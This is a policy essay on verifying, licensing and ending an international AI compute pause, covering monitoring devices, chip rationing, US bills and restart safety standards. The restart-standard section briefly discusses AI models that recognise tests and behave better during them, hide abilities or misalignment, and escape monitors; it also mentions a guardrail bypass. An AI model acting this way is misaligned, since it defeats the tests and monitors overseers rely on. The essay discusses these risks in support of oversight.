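| Declared work follows the rules | An owner openly runs a model that has failed a safety test | Tests on computers that protect both sides' secrets |
| Known data centres do no other work | Spare chips run a second job | Power meters and network taps |
| No large data centre is hidden | A secret building holds undeclared chips | Tracking chips from factory to scrapyard |

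A sensible cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected. If the chances of detecting the four kinds of violation were 95, 90, 90 and 30 percent, it would choose the last, and raising the other three to 99 percent would not change that choice. The monitoring devices would sit in known data centres, so hidden data centres are likely to remain the easiest way to cheat.

The RAND-led team identifies six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices: features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could cover all four parts of the problem, so one could catch what another missed.

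The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but states could probably circumvent the device layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. The most thorough taps, for example, would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. The team found a plausible answer to every method of evasion it considered, which is encouraging, but these answers are theoretical and draw on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

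The layers that rely on people may also weaken with time. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 insiders had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would do so. For a team of 30, the chance falls to 26 percent. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so a future secret project might need only a small, carefully chosen team. Monitoring would then have to rely more on devices.

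### The state of the work in 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the whole technical field at "barely 50 people" worldwide, by a measure it calls optimistic. The field has attracted more people who write about the technology than people who build it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, lists 27 people on its title page, more than half IFP's figure for the field, and several of them are scholars of politics and international relations.

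Two companies have begun to test monitoring equipment, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which describes the work as the companies see it. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted its equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's arrangement is a good one because a company that tests its own security product has an incentive to stop before it finds embarrassing flaws.

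Both projects are tiny compared with a data centre, and neither has shown that its equipment could withstand a determined state. IFP concludes that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Without better devices, it warns, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. The lack of devices makes governments more likely to choose a compute pause, because anyone can verify that a building is off. It also makes the pause harder to end, because there is not yet a way to verify much else.

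IFP wants the US government to lead a consortium with AI companies, chip designers and philanthropists. The consortium would decide what the devices have to prove, set deadlines, pay engineering teams, and give them clusters of chips for testing. Access to these test clusters is a major bottleneck. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. Few university laboratories could afford such a cluster, but a philanthropist could pay for one.

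The consortium would also run a contest. Each team would get a cluster of up to about 800 chips, drawing less than one megawatt, and sign mock agreements about its use. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. Finally, the consortium would build a complete data centre with the devices installed, to find out whether they work together at a reasonable cost.

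The plan is sensible and cheap by AI industry standards, but it has an American bias. A device that satisfies the US government may not satisfy China's, and Chinese engineers would have good reason to suspect a trap if they first saw the design after Americans had finished it. IFP does suggest that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries should probably also compete in the contest, using chips that neither government considers secret.

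### Plan A and its critics

The most detailed proposal to use these devices is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of its scenario *AI 2040*. The United States and China would find almost all AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country could inspect. Monitoring devices would then show what the chips were doing. The devices would take one to two years to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author has recommended grants to groups building them.

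Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and puts the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. The hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

The time estimate is harder to accept. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, hidden communication channels, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. One to two years may still be possible if governments suddenly treat the work as urgent, but a field of 50 people will not finish in that time at its present pace.

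Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by sharing research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman also doubts that any system can do without trust, since both governments would have to trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

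He is right that devices cannot create a bargain that neither government wants, but a lack of devices can prevent one that both might accept, as happened with a ban on underground tests in 1963. The objection is also weaker against a compute pause than against Plan A, which is meant to last at least a decade. The project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Two governments can pause for a year without settling who will lead in 2040, though each will still care who is ahead when the pause ends.

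Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and he calls research on verification a sensible investment. He and the AI Futures Project differ less on what to do next than his title suggests.

### What nuclear test monitoring took

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme for AI modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. The agency, then called ARPA, took on Vela in September 1959, while governments were still arguing about a test ban. Some of its scientists studied how to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and the programme paid for earthquake stations in dozens of countries. Other scientists built satellites to detect explosions in space, and the first pair were launched on 17 October 1963, a week after the test ban entered into force.

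That timing was fortunate, because the satellites took four years to develop. If Washington had waited for the treaty before starting, it would have had none until about 1967.

The Joint Verification Experiment went much faster. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would measure one of the other's underground nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited such tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans had not ratified it because they doubted they could check the limit from a distance. They wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure the explosion's size by timing how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from farther away. Both sides used their instruments in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

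The instruments already existed, so the two governments needed only eight months to agree on procedures, ship the equipment and drill the holes. They then spent almost two years writing detailed rules for future measurements. The 1974 treaty entered into force in December 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, calls for a much larger network of 337 stations and laboratories around the world to detect tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. An international group of scientists had been planning and testing such a system since 1976. Even so, the treaty's organisation did not certify the first stations until 2000, and about a tenth of the network remains uncertified 30 years after the treaty opened for signature.

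| Programme | Clock starts | First operation | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela satellites | ARPA takes on the work, September 1959 | October 1963, after 4 years | Satellites that could also watch the atmosphere, from 1967 |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Agreement to hold it, December 1987 | August 1988, after 8 months | Treaty rules in force, December 1990 |
| Test-ban network | Treaty opens for signature, September 1996 | First certified stations in 2000, after about 4 years | About 90 percent of sites certified after 30 years |

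A network for detecting nuclear tests can be useful before it is finished. When North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, little more than half of the stations were ready, but more than 20 of them recorded the explosion. Tremors cross borders, so a station in one country can detect an explosion in another. AI monitors would not have this advantage, because a tap in one data centre reveals nothing about any other, so every missing device would leave a gap.

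Setting up monitoring for AI would probably take between about eight months, if existing instruments are enough, and four years, if new ones are needed. Splitters, power meters and computers for the sealed room are already on sale, but nobody has shown that they work together against a hostile state. An AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment would be a good test. China and the United States could each open one ordinary data centre and let engineers from the other country install taps and meters and try to work out what it was running. They could do this before agreeing on a pause.

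### When a device raises an alarm

Vela also produced the best-known disputed alarm in arms control. On 22 September 1979, one of its satellites recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion between Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence officials thought it was. The US government has never settled the matter publicly.

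AI monitors would raise far more alarms. Suppose 50 data centres each recompute 1,000 pieces of work a day, and one recomputation in 100,000 fails for an innocent reason such as a faulty chip. That would produce a false alarm every two days on average. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting government treated every alarm as cheating, but if it ignored them, a cheat could pass off real violations as faults.

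Both governments therefore need to use testing to measure the normal fault rate and agree on what follows an alarm. The RAND-led team suggests starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. During a compute pause, the shutdown could come much earlier, since most of the world's chips would be off anyway.

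### A two-year schedule

The schedule below is a rough estimate. It assumes that the current prototypes basically work, that both governments take part from the start, and that engineers use taps, meters and sealed rooms instead of new chips.

| Months | Step | Could money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Governments agree on what the devices must prove and what information may leave the building | No |
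| 1–3 | Engineers recruit teams and set up test clusters | Yes |
| 2–7 | Several teams build competing prototypes | Partly, because specialists are scarce |
| 6–11 | Attackers try to defeat the prototypes, and engineers repair and retest them | Partly, because each repair needs another test |
| 10–12 | Each government examines the final design and takes sample devices apart | Very little |
| 13–16 | Factories make the devices | Yes |
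| 14–15 | Engineers try the first devices in one data centre in each country | Very little |
| 16–20 | Crews install devices in every data centre that stays on | Yes |
| 21–24 | Engineers fix faults and reduce false alarms | Partly |

The first devices would start operating in about month 14, with full coverage in month 20. Scher and Thiergart's sealed secure processors would take two to three years. The working draft on taps aims for deployment within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. That may be realistic for the parts, but it leaves little time to find flaws by attacking the devices.

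Extra money would most speed up the last stages, manufacturing and installation. If governments ordered components before the design was final, they would waste some of them but could save about two months of manufacturing. Extra crews could save perhaps two more months during installation. Money would speed up adversarial testing much less, and governments under pressure will be tempted to shorten it. A flaw that attackers find in month 8 delays the work by a few weeks, but finding the same flaw in month 20 could mean reopening every data centre.

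A deeper cut in compute would leave far fewer devices to install. Suppose each server holds eight chips and needs one device. A 99 percent cut would leave 25,000 servers, and 25 crews that each fitted 20 devices a day would finish in 50 working days. A 90 percent cut would leave 250,000 servers and require 250 crews to finish as quickly. Governments could also save time by leaving chips on only in a few dozen buildings with similar equipment, so that engineers would have far fewer layouts to learn and sealed rooms to build. They should not keep all the chips in one or two buildings, because 200,000 chips with a fast network between them could complete a large training run in about two weeks.

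On this schedule, a one-year pause would end just as governments approved a design, so human inspectors would have to do all the checking. In a two-year pause, the devices would cover every data centre for only about the last four months. But the work up to the approval in month 12 needs only small test clusters and a few hundred people, and governments could finish it before any pause began. Factories could then start making the devices on the day the chips were switched off, and crews could reach the last data centre about eight months later.

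## Licensing the compute that stays on and the return to full use

During a compute pause, a licensing office would approve models and decide who gets chips. A monitoring device can then confirm that a chip is running an approved model. From the first day, the office would ration the 1 to 10 percent of compute that stays on. Later, it would decide which developers may restart frontier training.

Rationing chips and approving a restart need different staff, because the first requires judging how badly a hospital or a bank needs chips and the second requires judging how dangerous a model might be. A mistake in rationing hurts that hospital's patients or that bank's customers, while a mistake in approving a restart could hurt everyone.

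### An application from filing to withdrawal

A group of 30 hospitals, for example, might apply to keep 400 chips running to read scans. Its application would list the chips' serial numbers, the building they are in, the models they run, and the effect of losing them, such as patients waiting two days for a result instead of an hour. A clerk would check the serial numbers against the chip register and return the application if it was incomplete.

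A reviewer who knows data centres then checks whether the hospitals need 400 chips. Billing records and power readings from the previous six months show how many they used. If use peaked at 260, the reviewer might recommend 300. A health specialist considers whether a smaller model would be enough.

A senior officer signs the licence, which names the building, the number of chips, the approved models and an expiry date. An officer who refuses a licence has to give written reasons, because the hospitals cannot appeal effectively against a decision they do not understand.

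Appeals go to people who had no part in the original decision, and then to a court. The office needs a rule for the chips while an appeal is pending, and a sensible one would keep essential services running and training switched off. American law may require quick decisions. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, partly because it put the burden of proof on the cinema owner and did not guarantee a prompt court decision. If courts treat AI models or their answers as speech, an office that licenses models will need clear criteria and short deadlines, and the government will have to justify each refusal. Rationing chips is probably less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

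Once a licence is in force, auditors compare it with the chips' logs and power readings and make unannounced visits. They also have to check for changes to the model. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can change a model's abilities with further training that uses very little compute, so the change would not trigger a compute threshold. A licence should therefore cover one version of each model, and the hospitals should file an amendment before they alter the model.

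If auditors find undeclared work, the office can withdraw the licence and send an inspector to confirm that the chips are off. But the patients still need their scans, and unless the office keeps spare licensed chips elsewhere to take over such work, it will end up tolerating violations by any essential service.

| Step | Information needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Serial numbers, location, models and purpose | Clerks with access to the chip register |
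| Review | Past use, power readings and the effect of a refusal | Data-centre engineers and specialists in the applicant's field |
| Decision | The reviewers' report and the number of chips left | Senior officers and lawyers |
| Appeal | The written reasons and any new evidence | A separate panel, then judges |
| Audit | Logs, meter readings and changes to models | Inspectors and software engineers |
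| Withdrawal | Evidence of the violation and a substitute for essential users | Lawyers and inspectors |

Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and each application takes one reviewer three working days. An office with 300 reviewers would need 20 weeks for the first round. If licences lasted only three months, the office would need about 460 reviewers to keep up with renewals. A deeper cut in compute would not reduce the work, because just as many organisations would apply and more of them would appeal.

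Hospitals cannot wait 20 weeks for a license, so the government would have to publish a list of permitted uses on the first day, let owners certify that they qualified, and check them later. Some owners would lie, and they might use their chips for months on work the office would have refused.

### Dividing a tenth of today's compute

If the world has 20 million AI chips, a 90 percent cut leaves 2 million. In practice each country would ration its own chips, but a single pool makes the conflicts easier to see. The claims in the table below are invented, and the last two columns show one way to divide the remaining chips.

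| Claimant | Chips claimed | Chips received after a 90 percent cut | Chips received after a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other essential services | 600,000 | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Safety research | 500,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Ordinary business | 10,000,000 | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| Reserve for appeals and emergencies | None | 200,000 | 20,000 |

After the 90 percent cut, essential services get everything they asked for and ordinary business gets 9 percent. If a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the compute per answer, companies could still serve almost as many customers as before, but with weaker models. After the 99 percent cut, even essential services get only a fifth of what they asked for, and the office has to choose between hospitals, emergency call centres and power grids.

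The categories also overlap. Many hospitals own no AI chips and use a commercial model that its developer runs for thousands of customers. To keep the hospitals' service running, the office would have to license the developer's chips and make the developer turn other customers away. Many companies would also claim to be essential. A bank might describe its customer chatbot as fraud prevention, and the office would need someone who understood banking to recognize that the claim was false.

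IFP would move compute from the riskiest automated AI research to wider use of existing models or to work that makes further research safer. A developer with most of its chips running can do both, but a developer with only a tenth of them running would have to reduce the compute available to businesses to do more safety research.

Safety research also conflicts with the purpose of the pause, because some experiments need a large connected cluster. If all 300,000 research chips were in one cluster, they could complete about three large training runs a month. The office could split the chips among small sites with slow connections, which would rule out some useful experiments, or it could keep them in one cluster and station inspectors in the building.

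Sharing chips by time of day would ease the shortage. If essential services needed 600,000 chips at the busiest hour but only 250,000 on average, researchers could use hundreds of thousands of them at night. But chips are easiest to monitor when they do the same job all day, and the researchers might need the fast cables that inspectors had removed.

### How the War Production Board rationed metal

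In 1942 the US government faced the same kind of shortage of steel, copper and aluminium. The armed forces had given so many orders the highest priority rating that mills could no longer use the rating to decide which order to fill first. The War Production Board then required large users to apply for metal individually, but this created a lot of paperwork and did not match the metal to the military's plans.

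On 2 November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan. Every quarter the board estimated the supply of each metal and divided it among a few "claimant agencies", such as the War Department, the Navy Department and the Office of Civilian Supply. Each agency divided its share among its contractors, who passed part of it on to their suppliers. Mills gave priority to orders that carried an allotment number. Makers of standard goods with many buyers, such as small motors, applied to the board through a separate procedure.

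The board was still working out the details after the announcement. It replaced some of the instructions in its *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) within 12 days, and by 21 December it was on its third list of standard goods. The first two main regulations followed on 12 January 1943. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), the plan went into partial operation on 1 April and full operation on 1 July, by which time it had fourteen claimant agencies. Those dates were 150 and 241 days after the announcement.

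A compute office could copy this design by giving each ministry a block of chips to distribute. The health ministry, for example, would divide its block among hospitals. The office would then make perhaps fourteen large decisions instead of 10,000 small ones, but each ministry would have reason to exaggerate its needs. Another wartime article from the U.S. Naval Institute complained that nobody had found a way to establish how much material users needed. Records of past chip use would make compute claims easier to check, though a ministry could still exaggerate how much its services were about to grow.

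The plan's benefit is hard to measure because munitions output was already rising steeply when it began. The plan also relied heavily on industry. Hundreds of the board's officials were executives on loan from companies that still paid their salaries, a practice Senator Harry Truman's committee had attacked in January 1942. A later federal study found that 100 companies received about two thirds of the value of the main war contracts. Military buyers chose most of those contractors, so the figure is weak evidence against the rationing plan, but it shows how contracts can concentrate in a small number of companies when hurried officials turn to suppliers they know.

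The government revived the plan during the Korean War. Although the design already existed, rationing didn't start until 1 July 1951, almost ten months after Congress passed the necessary law in September 1950. Time reported that the plan would control metal for defence and leave civilian producers to scramble for the rest. A compute office could do the same by reserving chips for essential services and safety research and letting businesses bid for the remainder. This would greatly reduce the reviewing, but somebody would still have to check that the winning bidders were not training forbidden models.

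### Taking over atomic energy and airport security

Congress could go further and put all large AI clusters under public ownership, as it did with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly on the materials that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Five months later, on 1 January 1947, the commission took over the army's laboratories and factories, along with roughly 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civil servants and 38,000 contractor employees. The contractors kept running the plants, so production did not have to stop. That spring the commission began licensing trade in uranium and thorium ore.

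It also inherited a small rationing scheme. The army had begun supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals and laboratories in August 1946, and advisers decided which requests to meet. The programme made more than 1,000 shipments in its first year. The isotopes came from a government reactor, so officials controlled the supply from the start. An AI office would have a much harder task, because it would be taking chips away from people who already used them.

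Truman did not name the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission until late October 1946, and the Senate took until April 1947 to confirm them. That month they told him that the country had hardly any atomic bombs ready for use, far fewer than most officials had assumed. The government's monopoly kept private companies from owning reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The commission then had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Critics accused it of being too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

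The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, had to hire far more people. President George W. Bush signed the law that created it on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September attacks. In February 2002 it took over the airlines' contracts with private screening companies, keeping the checkpoints open while it recruited. The first federal screeners started work in Baltimore on 30 April. By the legal deadline of 19 November 2002, more than 40,000 were working at about 430 airports. Some airports missed a separate year-end deadline for checking all luggage for explosives.

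Hiring quickly raised the cost of the main recruitment contract from $104 million to more than $700 million in under a year. Many screeners started before the government had finished their background checks, and the agency later dismissed more than 1,200 as unsuitable. The same mistake would do more harm at a licensing office, because a reviewer secretly working for someone else could copy companies' secrets.

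| Precedent | Clock starts | First operation | In place within a year | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Materials Plan | Announcement, 2 November 1942 | 150 days | Rationing of all three metals | Exaggerated claims and dependence on company executives |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Law signed, 1 August 1946 | 153 days | Control of the army's atomic plants, and ore licences | No private reactors until 1954 |
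| Airport security agency | Law signed, 19 November 2001 | 162 days | Federal screeners at about 430 airports | A sevenfold rise in one contract and late background checks |

The three precedents took about five months to begin operating, and each started with a large working organisation. The War Production Board already had about 20,000 staff, the Atomic Energy Commission got the army's plants, and the airport agency got the airlines' contractors. An AI licensing office would start with much less. The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that tests models. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for about 336 people, which would cover the 300 reviewers in the example above but leave little for testing.

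### Licensing without a law

The United States already has something close to licensing for AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that the president could lawfully have imposed licensing only under a new law or an existing power, and the order invoked neither.

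Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. The letter covered Mythos and Fable, two versions of Anthropic's most advanced model, and came after researchers had found a way around their safety guardrails. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes it as the first use of export controls directly on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a chaotic ban on foreign users. Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans too, and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

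OpenAI avoided a letter by complying earlier. On 26 June it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

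Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no formal test to pass. The episode shows that officials can block a model within a day if they already have the legal power. But a power over exports doesn't let them decide which American hospitals keep their chips.

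Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Licensing chips would cover more of these models than licensing the models themselves, because a company that runs a large open model for thousands of customers still needs a data centre.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would create a legal basis for licensing or something like it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The details on the FRONTIER Act's timing are from the bill's July version, which its sponsor has since revised.

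| Bill | Who tests models | What the government could block | When the powers would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days, with the main rules due within 180 days |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model without approval | Before each release |
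| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

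These are good protections against an order like the one in June, but they suit a single dangerous model better than a compute pause. To keep a model suspended for a year, the secretary would need a provisional order and four final ones, and two years would take eight final orders. The July version also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so it could rule out other ways of imposing a pause.

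The new regulator might also struggle to do its work. The July text created the post of its head, an under secretary for AI security, in one line of the definitions, and authorised no budget and no special pay for experts. That official would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create the most comprehensive licensing system of the three, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

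They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs to their development. Compute is one of the main inputs, so this clause could let the government set a compute budget for each developer. The sponsors describe the emergency powers as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

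The draft's biggest problem is the 18-month delay before most of its measures start. If Congress passed the draft on the first day of a two-year pause, those measures would start with six months left. In a one-year pause, they would start six months after the pause ended. The delay gives officials time to hire evaluators and write standards, so Congress could not simply delete it, but it could pass the law early enough for the delay to run before a pause begins.

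All three bills are mainly about models and their developers. They would not cover a hospital with 400 chips and an ordinary scan-reading model, so a pause would need a separate rationing law, closer to the one behind the Controlled Materials Plan.

### Whether licences protect the largest firms

Critics often object that licensing protects the companies that already dominate an industry. If an application costs $5 million in lawyers and tests, a start-up with $20 million will lose a quarter of its money, while a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI will use only 0.05% of that budget. The James Madison Institute also objects, on political grounds, that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of power for whichever administration inherits it. The June order lends this some support, since Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or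 wanted to crush a company they disliked.

The FRONTIER Act exempts small companies from most duties. In the July version, the strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. This is a good approach for a law in normal times, but it would not work in a compute pause, because everyone using the remaining industrial chips would need a licence, including small companies.

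But a pause without licences would protect large firms too. If every owner kept a tenth of its chips running, the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would keep the same share of the compute in use. A licensing office could do better by capping each company's share and setting some chips aside for small firms. A lottery would distribute the reserved chips more fairly than an auction, which the richest applicants would win. The office should also publish its decisions, so that journalists and rivals can see who gets the chips. None of this would stop a president from pressuring the office, though court review would make it harder.

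### Deciding who may restart

The return to full use would probably begin with ordinary services, because they can run models that the office has already approved. If the office let the number of running chips double every month, full use would return in a little over three months after a 90 percent cut, and in almost seven months after a 99 percent cut. The office could stop the increase at any step if inspectors found chips doing forbidden work.

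Each frontier training run would need its own licence, granted only to developers that met the safety criteria. The licence would name the cluster, cap the compute, and fix the points at which training had to stop for tests. A month-long run divided into four equal stages, for example, would stop about once a week. Evaluators would test the partly trained model after each stage, and the developer could continue only if the results stayed within the licence's terms.

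If one developer got a licence in March and its rivals got theirs in June, the first would gain three months, so each company would press the office to hurry its own application and look harder at everyone else's. The office could reduce this pressure by deciding all applications on the same few dates each year, though a developer that was ready early would have to wait.

The owners of idle chips would want quick decisions too. If 18 million chips were off, each had cost $30,000, and they lost a quarter of their value every year, the owners would be losing about $370 million a day. The law should treat a missed deadline as a refusal, so that officials don't approve a training run just because time has run out. For an essential service, it should let the existing licence continue.

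Only a few companies could afford to apply for frontier training, so the office might need fewer than a hundred reviewers. But they would have to understand frontier models well enough to disagree with the developers, and most people with that knowledge work for those developers or own their shares. The office could require reviewers to sell their shares and to wait a year or two before joining any company they had judged. These rules would make recruitment harder, so the government would have to pay reviewers well.

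## Safety standards and tests for restarting frontier training

The licensing office needs a standard to judge applications for new frontier training runs. Governments could probably agree on the text within a few months. It is much harder to know whether a model that met the standard would be safe, because that depends on unfinished research.

### What goes into a restart standard

A restart standard needs a measurable threshold for deciding which training runs it covers. A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to apply in advance, because a developer knows how many chips it will use and for how long. A threshold based on ability, such as whether a model can do a week of an engineer's work unaided, is more directly related to the danger, but nobody can measure a model's ability until the model exists. The standard could use compute to decide who must apply and ability to decide when a run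 has to stop.

The safety standard also has to list the required tests. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with a basic technical background to make biological weapons. Evaluators can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps with or without the model's help and comparing the two groups' success rates. Small trials can miss a real effect. If the model raised the success rate from 20 to 30 percent, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the difference about four times in five. Evaluators would need about 300 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

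The developer then uses the results in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to one. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

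This format lets a reviewer attack one claim at a time and makes weak arguments easier to spot. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66 percent. Developers can do better with claims that back each other up, so that a catastrophe would require several safeguards to fail at once.

Security rules should make the model hard to steal, and oversight rules should specify who monitors a training run and who can stop it. The developer also has to keep proving that its safeguards work. A security blogger's article, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. A safety case written during those months would have relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

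Finally, someone independent has to judge the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives reasonable criteria: evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money.

### A written standard and a valid one

A standard counts as written when the parties agree on its text, and as valid if the models that pass it are actually safe enough.

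The same written standard can give very different protection depending on how many dangerous models its test catches. Suppose that one in ten models submitted for approval is dangerous, and that the test passes 95 percent of the safe ones. If the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If it catches only 30 percent, perhaps because models behave better when they recognise a test, the chance is almost 8 percent, not much lower than the 10 percent before testing.

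| Part of the standard | Example of a written rule | What has to be true for the rule to work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every training run above 10^25 operations needs a licence | Smaller runs can't produce a dangerous model |
| Tests | A model fails if it helps novices simulate an attack | The model shows its full abilities during the test |
| Safety case | The developer must show that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Researchers know how to find such misalignment |
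| Security and oversight | Monitors check every action by an AI agent inside the company | The monitors recognise a dangerous action |
| Independent judge | Evaluators without financial ties decide | They can see the evidence and understand it |

A committee could write rules like these in a few weeks, but it would need experiments to find out whether the conditions in the last column hold. Nobody can set a reliable deadline for those experiments to succeed.

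### Three earlier pauses

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on provisional rules. Most experiments could resume if the laboratory's containment matched the experiment's estimated risk. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976.

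The rules ended the pause, but much of the evidence came later. The guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and the NIH did not approve the first such strain until late 1976. Scientists did not publish a direct test of the fear about tumour viruses until 1979. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious that way than as a virus. The biologists could set rules before they had this evidence because caution required fairly little sacrifice. They could do many of the same experiments in a better-sealed room and relax the rules later.

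The second pause followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors. Its staff had a list of urgent changes by July. In December President Carter urged the commission to finish its work within six months. The commission let one new reactor begin low-power tests in February 1980, published its requirements for new licences in June, and in August issued its first full-power licence since the accident.

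This pause also ended with new rules, though the president and the owners of finished reactors had pressed the commission to hurry. Engineers still did not know exactly what had happened inside the damaged reactor. They first got a camera into the core in July 1982 and later found that about half of it had melted. The commission did not adopt numerical safety goals for reactors until 1986. But it could require better instruments and operator training in 1980, because investigators already knew that confused operators had turned off the emergency cooling water.

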